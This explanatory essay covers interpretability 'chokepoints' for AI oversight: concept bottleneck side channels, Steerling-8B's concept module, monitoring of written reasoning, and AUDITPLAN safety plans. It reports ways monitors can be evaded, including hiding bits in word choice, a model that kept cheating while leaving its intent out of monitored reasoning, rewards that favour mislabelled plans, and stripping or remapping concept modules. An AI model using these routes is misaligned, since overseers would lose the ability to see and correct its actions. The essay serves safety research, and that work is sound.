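Some designs put the unlabelled information in a separate side channel. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how much image classifiers rely on these channels. They replaced the side channel's contents with a value that doesn't depend on the input, then counted how often the prediction stayed the same. A score of 100% means the side channel never changed the prediction.

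Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits, where the digits are the concepts and completely determine the sum. So a model may use a side channel simply because nothing in training discourages it.

In other cases, the model needs the side channel because the readable part is too simple. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. If the final step is a weighted sum, the model has to compute the combination elsewhere and send the result through the side channel.

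Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for predictions that change when the side channel is switched off. The penalty made models rely much more on their concepts. In one model that predicted whether a face looked young, accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it, so the penalty can lower accuracy only slightly when the concepts are nearly sufficient for the task.

This score is less useful for safety because it is an average. With 1,000 test inputs, the inequality that Debot and Marra use puts the true score within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured one, at 95% confidence. (Their example gives 2 points, which is too narrow.) If a model used its side channel to change the answer on one input in 10,000, a test of that size would miss it about 90% of the time, and an attacker would look for those inputs.

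### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier does. Sun and colleagues adapted the design to language models in 2025. The largest version so far is Steerling-8B, the concept model from the triage study. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs built it. The company extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, then trained a program to label over a trillion tokens of text with them.

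The concept module sits between the last layer and the output matrix. With h for the final vector, it computes

- k, a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts
- u, a weighted sum of directions for about three times as many unlabelled concepts, which the model learns by itself
- ε = h − k − u, whatever is left over

The output matrix then receives k + u + ε. If w is a token's row in that matrix, the token's score is k·w + u·w + ε·w, so anyone can calculate each part's exact contribution.

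However, the three parts always add up to h, so unless somebody changes one of them, the output matrix receives the same vector as it would without the module. The module divides the information into labelled and unlabelled parts but doesn't block any of it. During training, randomly dropping ε pushed the model to use the other two parts more, but in normal use all three are present.

Madsen and colleagues measured the share of each score that comes from concepts as

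(|k·w| + |u·w|) / (|k·w| + |u·w| + |ε·w|)

This measure averaged 0.88 before instruction tuning and 0.89 afterwards. These figures can overstate the role of known concepts, because u counts as a concept contribution even though nobody has named its contents. Opposing contributions also inflate the measure. If k adds 5 to a token's score, u subtracts 5 and ε adds 1, the measure is 10/11, or 0.91, although the net score is 1 and comes entirely from the leftover part, ε.

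The unlabelled concepts also have more capacity than the named ones. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts at a time. Selecting 32 of about 33,700 named concepts can encode roughly 360 bits, while selecting 128 of about 101,000 unlabelled concepts can encode roughly 1,400.

The evidence on whether the model needs ε is mixed. In trials with 1-billion-parameter models, leaving it out reduced capability enough that the researchers kept it. But Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* post reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. If this also holds for ordinary writing, the company could release a version without ε, which would close the widest unlabelled route.

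The loss in accuracy is also hard to isolate. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size, but those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models with and without the module and found a fixed offset in how performance scales with compute, rather than a loss that grows. The size of this offset is uncertain because the concept library made up most of the parameters in the smallest of these models.

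Training can also weaken the labels. To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues at first replaced the model's predicted concepts with the true labels, so that the model couldn't encode other information in them. Because true labels aren't available in normal use, they gradually switched entirely to the model's own predictions. Their measure of overlap between named and unlabelled concepts then rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning, and they aren't sure why.

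The labels can still help with diagnosis. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) traces instructions for an explosive device to named concepts and suppresses those concepts. The triage study is a reason for caution, since steering Steerling's concepts there worked no better than random changes. Basu and colleagues attribute this partly to nearly all the concepts being inactive, but Steerling uses only 32 of its 33,732 concepts at a time, so 99.9% of them are inactive by design. Their inactivity alone doesn't show that the concepts contribute little.

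### Written reasoning between forward passes

Models that reason in writing before they answer already have a partial chokepoint. For each token, the model makes one *forward pass*, a single run through its layers. It then chooses a token and starts again at the first layer with that token added. Attention lets the new position use what earlier positions computed, but layer 20, for example, can read only the vectors that entered layer 20 at those positions. Information can therefore pass to the same layer or a later one, but it can return to an earlier layer only through the chosen token.

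In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for monitoring a model's written reasoning because, if a task needs more steps in sequence than the model has layers, some intermediate results have to pass through the text. For example, if each step takes one layer, a 32-layer model needs at least four forward passes in sequence for a 100-step plan, so it has to pass results through the text at least three times.

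The argument doesn't cover short computations. If deciding to insert a familiar kind of bug takes ten steps, the model can do it within one forward pass without writing anything about it. Attention also carries whole vectors from earlier positions, so later tokens can use information that the text doesn't record.

The text may also contain information that a reader can't see. A choice between "so" and "therefore" can hold one bit, and 50 such choices in a long passage could encode an eight-letter word without changing what a reader understands.

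Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong optimisation pressure, the model kept cheating but learned to leave its intentions out of the text. A model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it, so counting only the cheating that the monitor caught would have overestimated the improvement. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong optimisation pressure on written reasoning.

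Written reasoning is therefore a useful chokepoint for long computations, as long as developers don't train against its contents and the model feeds tokens back into its first layer. If a developer fed back the final vector instead, each pass could carry forward up to 65,536 bits rather than 17, and people could no longer read what was carried forward.

### Committing to a plan before answering

A fixed format is easier to check than free text. In *AUDITPLAN*, Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) trained models to write a short safety plan before each answer. The plan labels the request as benign, a jailbreak or an attempt to extract hidden instructions, commits the model to answering, refusing or deflecting, and lists a few constraints. Users don't see the plan, but a program can log and check it. The three labels and three actions give nine combinations, or about 3 bits of information.

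The models first learned the format from examples, then trained with reinforcement learning on a reward that depends on the plan and the answer together. A "safe" answer here is one that suits the request, so refusing a harmless request doesn't count as safe.

| Plan | Answer | Main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Safe | +2 |
| Wrong | Safe | −0.5 |
| Correct | Unsafe | −2 |
| Wrong | Unsafe | 0 |
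| Malformed | Either | 0 |

The next table gives results, in percent, for a model with 3 billion parameters. The "ordinary reward" is the sum of separate scores for the plan and the answer.

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Answers that matched the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 1.0 | – |
| Answers only | 20.5 | 15.6 | – |
| Free-form explanation, then answer | 18.9 | 9.8 | 68.1 |
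| Plan, ordinary reward | 24.0 | 11.0 | 65.2 |
| Plan, combined reward | 11.6 | 2.0 | 80.1 |

With the ordinary reward, the model that wrote a plan resisted jailbreaks slightly less well than one trained only on answers. Resistance improved when the reward for a safe answer depended on a correct plan.

The plan still isn't a true chokepoint. About a fifth of answers didn't match it, and 28% of plans gave the wrong label. The model can also bypass the plan by attending directly to the user's request while writing the answer. Even when plan and answer agree, the same earlier computation may have produced both. A stronger test would change "refuse" to "answer" in the plan, leave the request alone and see whether the answer changes. Jampani and colleagues don't claim that the plan is guaranteed to reflect what happens inside the model.

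The reward also gives the model some incentive to disguise the contents. Once an answer is unsafe, the model loses 2 points if its plan is correct and none if its plan is wrong, so this part of the reward favours mislabelling the request. Other terms reward correct plans and safe answers, and label accuracy rose overall from 56% to 72%. But penalising a wrong plan with an unsafe answer by more than 2 points would remove the incentive with little downside.

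A separate program can enforce part of the commitment. Jampani and colleagues suggest one that substitutes a standard refusal when the plan is malformed, or when the plan is to refuse but the model answers anyway. The program would still let through a dangerous request that the model had labelled benign. It might also make the model less useful. About 17% of the 3-billion-parameter model's plans were malformed, and if the rate was the same for harmless requests, the program would refuse roughly that share of them.

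### One checkpoint, several or all of them

AUDITPLAN and concept bottleneck models each rely on one point of inspection. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that one is too few, because it exposes only one stage of a many-step computation and so can't show which step caused a bad output. Yang also thinks that making the whole model readable would reduce the number of concepts it can store too much. A model can store far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. If every direction had to have one clear meaning, Yang argues, the number of concepts would fall from exponential to linear in the number of dimensions.

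As a compromise, Yang proposes several readable checkpoints within each forward pass. The models would combine neural networks with explicit symbols, for example in a chain of logical steps where a network judges how well each step matches the text. Existing models of this kind use small networks on narrow tasks, and the paper includes no experiments.

The evidence that one checkpoint isn't enough is weak. Yang cites the triage study, which tested whether changing Steerling's concepts corrected its mistakes, not whether the concepts could identify the source of a mistake or whether a second checkpoint would have helped. Yang also cites a theoretical result that any efficiently computable function can be broken into a network of simple steps. But a network with many steps can still have one point that every route passes through, like the field for the refund amount.

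The number of checkpoints a developer needs depends on their purpose. The shop can block a refund above $500 by checking only the final amount, but it needs earlier checkpoints to find which of ten steps produced a wrong amount. One checkpoint halfway narrows the error to five steps, and four evenly spaced checkpoints narrow it to two. Yang's argument is therefore much stronger for diagnosis than for blocking. Adding checkpoints also doesn't help much if the same unlabelled side channel bypasses them all.

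Yang makes a related objection to written reasoning, that an auditor can only reject text the model has already generated. That matters less for an agent whose harmful acts are payments or commands, because a monitor can still stop them after reading the reasoning.

The claim about full readability is partly right. Steerling has about 135,000 concept directions, a quarter of them named, in a vector of roughly 4,000 numbers, so readable concepts don't each need their own dimension, at least at one checkpoint. Making the computation between checkpoints readable is a different problem, and the best evidence on its trade-offs comes from *weight-sparse transformers*.

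In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for one simple task, leaving only the circuit that performed it. One task was to close quoted text in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head carried the result to the end of the text. Circuits like this were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. But sparser models were less capable for their size, and the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

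A small circuit is easier to read, but sparse weights don't force a computation through it. Because the model still has a residual stream, a second circuit could produce the same answer by another route. Sparse weights would therefore help an auditor understand a bottleneck more than they would help a developer create one. A developer could combine sparse weights with a bottleneck by making only the part of the model that writes the safety decision sparse, though nobody seems to have tried this in a large model.

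### Keeping the chokepoint in place

A developer who runs the model can enforce a chokepoint from outside it, using a program that blocks any action without a valid plan and that users can't switch off. Anyone else who has the weights can run AUDITPLAN without that program, much as they can remove a single refusal direction. Removing Steerling's concept module would be even easier. Because the three parts add up to h, anyone with the weights can pass h straight to the output matrix and get the same answers without the concepts.

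A chokepoint would be harder to remove if the model's abilities depended on it, as knowledge of a subject depends on its module in GRAM. A version of Steerling without ε would come closer to this dependence, because the output matrix would receive only what the concepts carried. An attacker could still train a new connection that bypassed the concepts. Developers could test how much protection the dependence gives by deleting the chokepoint and measuring how much training the model needs to recover its abilities, which is a variant of the relearning test.

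Fine-tuning could also leave the chokepoint in place but change what its concepts represent. If a model learned to represent requests about explosives with the concept for cooking, every request would still pass through the chokepoint and the log would look normal. After each round of training, a developer would therefore have to check the concepts against newly labelled text, including text written to elicit the wrong concepts.
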